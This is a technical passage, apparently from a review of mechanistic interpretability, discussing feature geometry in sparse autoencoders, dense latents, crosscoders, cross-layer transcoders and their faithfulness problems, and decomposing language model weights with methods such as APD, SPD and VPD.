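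They tested this first on artificial activations in 128 dimensions. The data contained 48 shapes of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and each activation was the sum of points from four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, 3 to 25 of them active. The shapes shattered when very few latents were active and became diluted when many were.

Capture was best when about four latents were active, but it cannot have been complete, because four of these shapes need about ten dimensions on average. The test was also mild, since all 48 shapes need roughly as many dimensions as the space has. A language model that relies on superposition would pack them far more tightly.

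Bhalla and colleagues tested a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 19, using nine concepts that included temperature, age, colour and year. They varied each concept across a large set of texts, most built from a fixed template such as "They are 30 years old". The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. When they moved an activation from the average for one value of a concept to the average for the next, the model's words changed gradually, for example from "cold" to "warm". Gradual change in the output is not conclusive, as the weekdays show, but temperature and age at least have meaningful intermediate values.

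None of the five SAE designs captured these shapes compactly. As Bhalla and colleagues added latents, the reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions each shape needs. Some of this excess is unavoidable, since latents that cannot be negative need at least three directions to represent a circle around the origin. Some may be a sensible division of a year into two parts rather than a failure, since many of the latents for years fired on years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade.

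The latents for one shape can still be identified afterwards from when they fire. Latents for Monday and Tuesday, for example, may point in quite different directions, but they belong together because one is silent whenever the other is active. Bhalla and colleagues set $s_i$ to +1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is not, and fitted the Ising model from physics:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

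The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires, and $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together or apart, given the state of all the others. Capture produces positive values of $J_{ij}$ within a group, shattering produces negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture.

This grouping method recovered the groups and shapes in the artificial data. In Llama, it found temperature, colour and political bias without those concepts being specified in advance, and a new group for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. It also separated three known concepts, while grouping by the similarity of decoder vectors, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not. That comparison involved only nine latents. Bhalla and colleagues themselves regard grouping after training as an unreliable workaround because many latents respond to more than one thing.

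### Dense latents

Most SAEs contain some latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and a few fire on more than half. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of these latents reflect something in the network. The alternative is to treat them as a defect of training and add a penalty to remove them.

Researchers took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

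The experiment rules out the idea that SAEs produce dense latents regardless of the data, but it does not prove that each dense latent is a feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and removing the subspace would have removed those mixtures too.

Dense latents usually come in pairs with opposite directions because latents cannot be negative. If the network represents a quantity that is −2 on one token and 3 on the next, the SAE needs one latent for each sign, so two dense latents represent a single dense direction.

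Some of these directions have clear roles. In early layers, some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. In the last layer, 21 of them promote or suppress words that begin with a particular letter. Others regulate how confident the model is. When Sun and colleagues fixed the value along one such direction, the spread of the model's predictions changed, but it changed much less when they also froze the scaling step before the output.

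A few pairs of middle-layer latents seem to have no fixed meaning. One pair switched between casino facts and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Steering with these latents in a given text moved the output towards the topic each latent had tracked in that text. When a language model compared the results with examples from other texts, it usually could not tell which latent had been used. If this holds up, a description based on many texts is the wrong way to interpret such a latent.

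The 21 letter latents made up 20% of the dense latents in that layer, which implies about 105 dense latents in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A basis is still fairly sparse if a few dozen directions are often active and the rest are sparse. But sparsity cannot determine the axes within the dense part, because directions that are nearly always active together can be rotated, like the two Gaussian sources in independent component analysis. Sun and colleagues accept that their latents may span the right space without matching the true directions. They explained fewer than half of the dense latents, mostly in one model.

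### The unexplained residual

The reconstruction error of SAEs could contain a larger dense part. This error falls towards a level above zero as dictionaries grow, and researchers at OpenAI suggested that the remainder might have a denser structure than SAE latents can express.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark examined the reconstruction error of 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The best linear map from the activation to the error predicted 15 to 72% of the error's variance. The size of this share suggests that SAEs largely miss some whole subspaces. Large and small SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens.

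In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, however, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided L0 (the number of active latents) was held fixed. It shrank when L0 rose. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less well than one trained on the linear part, and its latents were less interpretable. The nonlinear part still accounted for a share of the damage to next-token prediction proportional to its size.

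Shapes with many dimensions could explain this floor. So could a dense part of the representation, which would also explain why allowing more active latents helped. Simple circles cannot explain the floor, because 32 latents would leave only 0.3% of a circle's variance unexplained.

But a poor dictionary could also be the cause. In an artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, three SAE designs left a third of the variance unexplained in perfectly sparse data. Engels, Smith and Tegmark tried a better search for active latents, which reduced the nonlinear part of the error only slightly. But Choi and colleagues found that such a search helps little if the dictionary is poor. The constant error floor is also an extrapolation from SAEs published in 2024, and may not hold for newer training methods or much larger dictionaries.

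### Larger linear units

Defenders of the linear picture can accept circles and simply use larger units. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of a few low-dimensional features,

$$h = \sum_i V_i\,f_i$$

where the columns of $V_i$ span the subspace of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is a point in that subspace. A block-sparse dictionary follows this idea by assigning latents to groups and penalising $\sum_g \lVert z_g\rVert_2$, the sum of the groups' lengths.

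This removes the incentive to split a circle among many latents. Two latents that can take negative values represent the point at angle $\theta$ as $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Their group has length 1 at every point and reconstructs every point exactly, so adding latents would improve neither term of the loss.

Grouping introduces a new source of error, because the penalty can merge separate features that merely tend to occur together. If two features of strength 1 occur together, the penalty is 2 when they are in separate groups but only $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ when they share one. Researchers also have to choose the group size, and the axes within a group are arbitrary, so different runs can reproduce only the subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues' reproducible subspaces are compatible with this, though they had far more than two dimensions.

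Bhalla and colleagues provide a partial test, because they group latents after training instead of training a dictionary with groups. Decoder vectors matched poorly between SAEs of different designs, but on inputs from a single concept, the latents' values formed much the same shape in every SAE. They conclude that SAEs share the geometry but not the individual latents.

We would expect this result if the network used larger units, but we would probably see it anyway. Bhalla and colleagues observe that any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, so the shared shape could come from good reconstruction alone, whether or not the network treats the shape as a unit. A two-dimensional unit may even be the wrong choice for the days of the week. If Gupta and colleagues are right, seven separate latents describe the states the model uses, while a plane also includes the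 points between them, which the model doesn't use.

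## Representations spread across layers

Most of the dictionaries discussed so far decompose the activations of a single layer. But a language model may carry one feature through many layers, or use several layers to build it. In either case, a dictionary for one layer gives a distorted picture of the network even if it decomposes that layer perfectly.

### One running total

All the layers of a transformer work on the residual stream. Each layer reads the current vector, computes an update $u^\ell$ and adds it:

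$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + u^{\ell}$$

A feature that layer 2 adds is therefore still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it, but it may become harder to read. In many models, the length of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, and each layer rescales its input before reading it. If the length grew by 5% per layer, an unchanged feature would lose more than half of its relative size between layers 2 and 20. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Circuit Tracing* that a model must amplify a feature repeatedly to keep it readable.

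When each layer has its own dictionary, a feature that persists across layers gets a separate latent in each one. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two features persist through five layers. In the third and fourth layers, the network combines them into a third feature, which persists to the fifth. Five SAEs, one per layer, would need 13 latents: five for each of the original features and three for the new one. A diagram of the computation would consist mostly of arrows from a feature to itself in the next layer, although the network computed only one new feature.

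The opposite problem arises when several layers build a feature together. Each update changes the residual stream only partly, so neighbouring layers receive similar inputs and can work almost in parallel. The cross-layer superposition hypothesis is that networks use this near-parallelism to represent features as overlapping combinations of neurons from several layers. To see what a one-layer dictionary would then miss, suppose that layer 5 writes the first coordinate of each of the three colours in the earlier example and layer 6 writes the second.

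| Colour present | Layer 5 writes | Layer 6 writes |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −1/2 | √3/2 |
| Blue | −1/2 | −√3/2 |

A dictionary for the output of layer 5 cannot distinguish green from blue, and one for the output of layer 6 cannot detect red. An SAE on the residual stream after layer 6 receives both coordinates but cannot show how the two layers produced them. Cross-layer superposition is therefore mainly a problem for dictionaries of layer outputs, such as transcoders.

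### How far latents carry over

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) measured how many latents persist from one layer to the next in GPT-2 Small, using existing SAEs with 24,576 latents per layer. They ran the model on 10 million tokens and correlated each latent's activity with that of every latent in the next layer. They counted a latent as passed on if its highest correlation was at least 0.95.

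Some latents formed long chains of near-copies across layers. One for "panic" had a near-copy in each of the first six layers, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The automatic descriptions of these copies ranged from "instances of the word 'panic'" to words about urgency or crisis, so a reader might have mistaken the copies for different features. But at every layer, more than half of the latents had no such counterpart, and in the later layers the share reached 80%.

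When a latent has no counterpart in the next layer's SAE, the network may have dropped the feature, or the SAE may have failed to learn it. To check for the second possibility, Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing latents' directions in the next layer's reconstruction error and found no sign of them. They suggest that the features had split or merged. In one case, a latent for Estonia fired almost only when two latents in the previous layer were both active, one for the Baltic region and one for Estonian place names.

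The check assumes that a feature keeps its direction from one layer to the next, and its threshold of 0.95 is strict. Seed instability also contributes to the turnover, so a baseline comparing two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds would make the results easier to interpret.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) avoided the matching problem by training a single SAE on the activations of all layers, with each layer's vector as a separate example. For any one token, most latents were active at a single layer, but that layer varied from token to token. The researchers had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on.

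To measure this spread, they treated a latent's activity as a distribution over layers and computed its variance. A latent that fires only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another has a variance of 0 for each token but 9 for the two together. In the models they compared, a latent's variance for a single token was about 1 to 10% of its variance across all tokens.

The finding that features rarely persist across layers depends on what counts as the same feature. A shared SAE identifies a feature by its direction, so if the network moves the feature to a new direction at each layer, a different latent will represent it each time. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, which uses a learned linear map for each layer to translate its activations into the terms of the last layer. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers for a single token,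 but the overall results were similar. However, one map per layer cannot correct for features that move in different ways. The growth of the residual stream may also push an unchanged feature out of the 32 latents that this TopK SAE allows to be active.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder identifies a feature by when it is active, so the direction can change. Lindsey and colleagues compute each latent's value from all layers at once and then reconstruct every layer from the same values:

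$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{enc}\,a^{\ell}(x) + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\ell}(x) = W^{\ell}_{dec}\,f(x) + b^{\ell}_{dec}$$

Here $a^\ell(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$. Each latent $i$ has one value $f_i$ but a separate decoder vector $d_i^\ell$ for every layer. The loss, with the strength of the penalty written as $\lambda$, is

$$L = \sum_\ell \lVert a^\ell - \hat a^\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell\rVert$$

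so a latent pays for every layer to which it writes. In the example with three features, a crosscoder could need only three latents instead of 13.

Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss, which means that layers share much of their structure, but it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. The crosscoder also described the whole model with far fewer active latents, but this comparison counts a persistent crosscoder latent once and its copies in separate SAEs up to 18 times. The smaller count helps someone reading the description, but it is not evidence that any single layer has a sparser code than SAEs had found.

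Lawson and colleagues had considered a similar design and rejected it. Early layers mostly represent the current token, while later layers represent more of its context, so they doubted that one set of latents should describe both. A crosscoder of this kind also needs the activations of every layer to compute a latent, which obscures the layer at which the feature arose. Lindsey and colleagues tested a version in which each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. This version follows the order of the network's layers, but its dictionary had to be three to four times as large to perform as well.

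### Joint construction or amplification

Crosscoder latents provide some evidence for cross-layer superposition, although features persisting across layers could explain much of it. Most latents had their longest decoder vector at one layer and gradually shorter ones in the layers before and after it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern could appear whether several layers build a feature together or one layer creates it and later layers amplify it.

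Decoder directions also drifted substantially across layers, even where the latent remained strong. The residual stream's additions alone would leave a feature's direction unchanged, so something must be rewriting these features. Similarly, when a crosscoder was trained on the input and output of one block of neurons, many latents appeared on both sides of the block, often along rather different directions, as if the block had copied the feature without computing anything new from it.

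Drift rules out purely passive persistence but does not establish cross-layer superposition, because the later layer could be copying from the earlier one rather than sharing the work with it. A more direct test would remove the earlier layer's contribution from the later layer's input. If the later layer still makes its own contribution, the two are working in parallel. If that contribution disappears, the later layer was only amplifying or transforming what it received. The case for cross-layer superposition in language models currently rests more on plausibility than on such a test. It is plausible because a network with more layers than a computation needs can split one step between two of them.

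### False differences between models

A crosscoder can also take activations from two models instead of two layers. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Between four and five thousand latents had decoder vectors of appreciable length only for the base model, and about as many only for the fine-tuned model. Most of these latents were hard to interpret, though they might represent what fine-tuning removed and added. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things.

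The sparsity penalty can create some of these differences. Suppose both models represent a concept, the fine-tuned one with strength 1 and the base model with strength 0.2. For a true strength $\beta$, the crosscoder chooses the reconstructed strength $r$ that minimises

$$(\beta - r)^2 + \lambda r, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r = \max(0,\ \beta - \lambda/2)$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, the reconstructed strength is 0.8 in the fine-tuned model and exactly 0 in the base model. The latent looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model even though both models have the concept.

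The penalty also does not favour representing a shared concept with one latent. Two exclusive latents that fire together incur exactly the same penalty as one shared latent with the same two decoder vectors, because the length of each vector is added separately. Only the limited size of the dictionary favours sharing.

Changing the penalty can remove both problems. If it used the length of the two decoder vectors joined together, the strengths in the example would shrink to about 0.80 and 0.16, which preserves their ratio. BatchTopK, which some researchers now use for crosscoders, has no penalty on length. It also favours shared latents, because a shared latent fills one of the limited active places while two exclusive latents fill two. These false differences therefore come from the objective and are not evidence against crosscoders themselves.

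### Cross-layer transcoders

To trace computations across layers, Ameisen and colleagues built a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of the neuron blocks at that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{enc}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{dec}\,a^{\ell'}$$

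Here $a^\ell$ now stands for the values of the latents that read from layer $\ell$, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted output of that layer's neuron block. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert d_i^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $d_i^\ell$ is all of a latent's decoder vectors joined into one. The tanh flattens out for large values, so the penalty comes close to counting active latents.

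The largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents and a normalised error of about 11.5% with 88 latents active per token. A dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents and an error of 21.7% with 235 active.

Ameisen and colleagues then replaced all the neuron blocks of the 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions and ran the resulting model on its own. It chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded the easiest tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, 50% agreement is too low to treat the replacement as equivalent to the network.

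To study a particular prompt, they therefore add the reconstruction errors back as constants, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly, and keep the attention patterns fixed. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are active latents, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs, and whose edges are the direct effects between them.

Writing to many layers makes these graphs simpler. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder at each layer. On one example prompt, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input, rather than to error terms, was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with separate ones.

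The graphs are still large, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes often remain. Ameisen and colleagues group these by hand into clusters with a similar role, which requires them to judge which differences between latents matter.

### Skipping steps

A latent that writes to many layers can also bypass intermediate computations. Suppose layer 1 of a network derives "France" from "Paris", and layer 2 derives "French" from "France". A faithful dictionary has a "Paris" latent that writes "France" into layer 1's output, and a "France" latent that reads it and writes "French" into layer 2's output. A cross-layer transcoder could instead use a single "Paris" latent that writes both.

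The two versions predict every layer's output equally well, but the shortcut has a lower penalty. If every value is 1 and every decoder vector has length 1, the decoder vectors of the faithful version's two active latents have a total length of 2, while the shortcut's one active latent has a joined decoder vector of length $\sqrt 2$. The same arithmetic favoured absorption. Only an intervention reveals the difference between the versions. If someone replaces "France" with "Japan" between the layers, the network outputs "Japanese", but the shortcut still outputs "French".

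*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small network that computes a known Boolean function in several steps. The transcoder replaced this computation with a sum of single steps, which gave the right results by a different method from the network's. Common sparsity penalties favoured this solution. In real language models, transcoders for separate layers and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different mechanisms for the same behaviour. This evidence is preliminary, and because the true mechanism is unknown, the disagreement alone does not show which of the two is wrong.

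Ameisen and colleagues had already described a case where a cross-layer transcoder may hide steps the network takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed a chain of latents for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced one another over many layers. The cross-layer transcoder moved all the Copenhagen latents to layer 1, so its graph no longer showed the two concepts reinforcing each other. If the network does rely on that reinforcement, the simpler graph is wrong about how it reaches its answer.

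Penalising each decoder vector separately, as in the crosscoder loss, would raise the total length in the shortcut from $\sqrt 2$ to 2 and so remove that part of its advantage. But as long as the tanh flattens the penalty, one active latent would still incur a smaller penalty than two. Sparsity alone cannot distinguish a persistent feature from a shortcut past a computation, so a penalty that gave one latent no advantage over two would also stop favouring the merging of true copies of a persistent feature, which was the reason for writing to many layers.

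Shortcuts are limited because a latent's value before its threshold is a sum of contributions from the inputs. For addition, the values for 1+4 and 2+3 therefore have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4. A latent that fires on both 1+4 and 2+3 must also fire on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, so no single latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A separate latent for each pair of numbers would work, but the number of latents needed grows quickly.

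The cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku kept intermediate steps of addition. For 36+59, some latents responded to a 6 and a 9 as the final digits, others tracked the approximate size of the sum, and later ones combined the two. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added final digits of 9 and 9. Suppressing the latents for a final 9 gave 91, which has no similarly simple explanation.

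### Replacing a computation with a lookup

Transcoders confined to one layer can be unfaithful too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each input. The layer does this exactly with two neurons per input:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

On random sparse inputs, the transcoder learned these same units. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder added a latent that recognised this input and produced the whole answer. This lookup needs one active latent for the repeated input, instead of the three that the correct method needs. Lookups appeared when the product of the repetition rate and the strength of the sparsity penalty was large enough.

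The lookup gives the correct output for the repeated input but misrepresents how the output depends on that input. Suppose the memorising latent is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and all other latents are inactive near the repeated input. If $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1), but the lookup gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

This suggests a remedy. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah added the penalty

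$$\lVert J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$$

where $F$ means the sum of squares over all entries. An estimate from random directions makes it cheap to compute. In the toy example, the lookup disappeared, although some of the remaining latents were slightly rotated. Olah presents the result as preliminary and doubts that a transcoder should match the Jacobian of a real network perfectly, because superposition adds many small dependencies that are only interference.

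Ameisen and colleagues also rely on the network's response to small changes, but they use it to check the dictionary after training. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the real model. This is a fair test only for indirect effects, because their procedure nearly guarantees that the direct effects will agree.

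They also applied the same perturbations to the real model and to the error-corrected replacement. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse, even though they reconstructed the activations better. Separate transcoders gave broadly similar results, though in the largest dictionaries their errors built up slightly faster. By this measure, writing to many layers does not make a transcoder less faithful overall, even if it hides particular steps.

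### What more layers leave unsolved

Neither kind of transcoder explains attention. Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns at the values the model produced, so their graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph for the next word shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It omits the step in which the model finds the word that followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer. An explanation would need to cover pairs of latents, one at each token, and possibly attention spread over several heads.

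Feature splitting also occurs in dictionaries that span many layers. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, and the latents became less general as the dictionary grew. If splitting came only from analyzing one layer at a time, a cross-layer dictionary should have reduced it.

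One-layer dictionaries count a feature again at each layer where it persists. This is evidence against using them to describe the whole network, but it has little bearing on whether each layer has a sparse linear basis. Crosscoders largely correct the repeated counting and still work from activations. The faithfulness problems are more general, affecting any dictionary used to infer a computation from recorded activations, whether it covers one layer or all of them. They arise because two mechanisms can produce the same activations on every training text and still respond differently to a change. An SAE avoids this particular error only because it isn't meant to describe the computation.

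Both the Jacobian penalty and the perturbation tests address the problem by using information about how the network responds when its inputs or internal states change, which recorded activations do not contain. That response depends on the weights, which is an argument that activations alone are the wrong object to decompose. The argument does not yet favour parameter components over transcoders trained to match the response.

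## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Since 2025, a small group of researchers has tried to split a network's weights into parts so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input.

### The case for the weights

An activation depends on both the network and its input, so a dictionary of activations can pick up structure from either. In Olah's toy experiment, the transcoder gained a lookup latent when one input became common, though the layer it imitated hadn't changed. SAEs also found interpretable latents in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Goodfire, which developed the newest weight-based method, compares activations to a model's thoughts and argues that reading them doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them.

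*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradient descent encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, so the weights are the natural place to look for them. It describes a mechanism as a vector with one entry for every weight in the network. For example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but together they form one direction in the space of all weights. Removing that direction should change the output only when the network uses the fact. Such a vector can also span attention heads, and it can act on a plane in activation space as easily as on a single direction.

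Weight decomposition replaces the linear hypothesis that a few directions add up to each activation with another, that many mechanisms add up to the weights and only a few are in use at a time. In a LessWrong discussion of *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, its developers said that observations from several areas had suggested to them that weights combine linearly.

There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum, so Braun and colleagues add two requirements. The network should need as few components as possible on each input, and each component should be as simple as possible. The earlier example of three colours in a plane shows how these requirements can select an answer. The matrix that turns the strengths of red, green and blue into an activation splits into three parts:

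$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12\\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&-\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0&-\tfrac12\\0&0&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

If only red is present, the green and blue parts multiply zero, so we can remove them without any effect. We can also remove them when the network reads the colours back. Without the green part, the dot product for green changes from −1/2 to 0, and ReLU turns both into 0. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, would give only two parts here, and the choice of those two would be arbitrary because the matrix stretches every direction in the plane equally.

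### From gradient estimates to random ablation

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains a set of components that add up to the network's weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the top few components and penalises any change in the output. Another penalty keeps the components simple by favouring low-rank matrices, which are sums of a few products of a column and a row. APD recovered, with small errors, the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one whose mechanisms spanned several layers. But each component is as large as the whole network, so 100 components take 100 times the memory.

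*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced SPD, a method that needs fewer computing resources than APD and splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, a full component needs about 2.4 million numbers, while a rank-one subcomponent needs only 3,840. SPD also replaced the gradient estimates with a trained network that predicts which subcomponents can be removed on each input, and it tests these predictions by removing random amounts of those subcomponents. The paper reports that SPD is less sensitive to its settings than APD and identifies the mechanisms of toy models better.

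Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to transformers. They worked outside the group that developed SPD but discussed the work with its members. Their toy transformer had to find an earlier copy of a marker token and repeat the token that had followed it. This takes two steps, and SPD recovered both. It used a single subcomponent in five of the six attention matrices they report and 11 in the sixth, probably because that matrix must carry the identity of any of 128 tokens.

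They also decomposed GPT-2 Small on just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing one or two subcomponents in the first layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete but hardly affected its answer for the other. As Christensen and Smith acknowledge, earlier work showed that researchers can edit a fact in a place where the network does not store it, so this result alone doesn't establish that the network stores the fact in those subcomponents.

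### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to decompose a whole language model in this way. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads the activation along the direction $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. The matrix $\Delta$ holds whatever the subcomponents leave out. As in the example of the three colours, there can be more subcomponents than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

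Every subcomponent has a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each token. A value of 0 means that we should be able to remove the subcomponent there without changing the model's output, and 1 means that we should not. To test these values, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

and runs the model with the masked weights. If $g = 1$, the mask is always 1. If $g = 0$, it can be anything from 0 to 1, and the output should stay the same for every choice.

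Training minimises five losses:

- The stochastic reconstruction loss measures how much the output changes when $r$ is random.
- The adversarial reconstruction loss measures the change when a second optimiser chooses $r$ to do as much damage as possible.
- The importance loss is the sum of $g^p$ over all subcomponents. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a count of the important subcomponents.
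- The frequency loss penalises subcomponents that are important on many tokens.
- The last loss keeps $\Delta$ small.

The frequency loss is meant to separate unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 on $n$ tokens in a batch adds $n\log_2(1+n)$ to the loss. One subcomponent used on eight tokens adds 25.4, while two that are each used on four tokens add 18.6 in total. The importance loss would be the same in both cases.

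Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list, the network that predicts the importances has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model they decomposed. VPD's subcomponents explain what the model can do, but nobody has interpreted the network that predicts which of them matter on a given input.

### Why free ablation should prevent splitting

Suppose a network multiplies a number by a weight of 1 in every context. A transcoder could replace this step with two latents, one active only on legal texts and the other only on recipes. Each would perform the full multiplication when active.

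If VPD made the same split, each subcomponent would need a weight of 1 to produce the correct output alone. In a legal text, the recipe subcomponent would have an importance of 0, so its mask could take any value up to 1. With a mask of 1, the two subcomponents would together multiply the number by 2, giving the wrong output. Giving each subcomponent a weight of 1/2 would avoid this, but then both would be important everywhere, which would incur a larger penalty than not splitting at all.

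Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme version, with a separate component for every text in the training data. If the test only involved removing all the unused components together, this lookup table would reproduce every output perfectly without describing the network at all. The lookup table fails when the output must stay the same whichever unused components are kept or removed. The same requirement should allow explanations of single inputs to add up to an explanation of the whole model, because the components needed for one input can be kept on another without changing the output.

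### Results on a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the word embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning that each had an average importance above one in a million. The model used about 205 of them per token, which is eight or nine per matrix.

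To measure interpretability, they showed a language model several passages on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Once they ignored importances below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents.

They then tested for splitting by varying the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the number in the main run. The number of live ones stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This is lower than 9,972 because "live" here means activating at least once per million tokens, a different definition.) In transcoders, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. One would expect a flat count if the weights have a definite number of parts.

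A second comparison is harder to interpret. In transcoders with about 4,000 latents, 57% had more than one match in a dictionary of about 32,000, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest. But the VPD figure would also be low if most subcomponents had no match at all, which may well be the case because they were not very similar across sizes.

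### Attention across several heads

Transcoders replace neuron blocks and leave attention unexplained. VPD treats attention matrices like any others. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from an earlier one, and each pair of query and key subcomponents contributes separately to the result. Leaving out the adjustment for the distance between the tokens, the score is

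$$\text{score} = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c\cdot x)\,(u_c\cdot u_{c'})\,(v_{c'}\cdot x')$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the activations at the current and the earlier token, $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents.

In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are important on almost every token. Their contribution appears in several heads and is largest when the tokens are close together. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. Researchers studying one head at a time would probably have credited this behaviour to the head where it is strongest.

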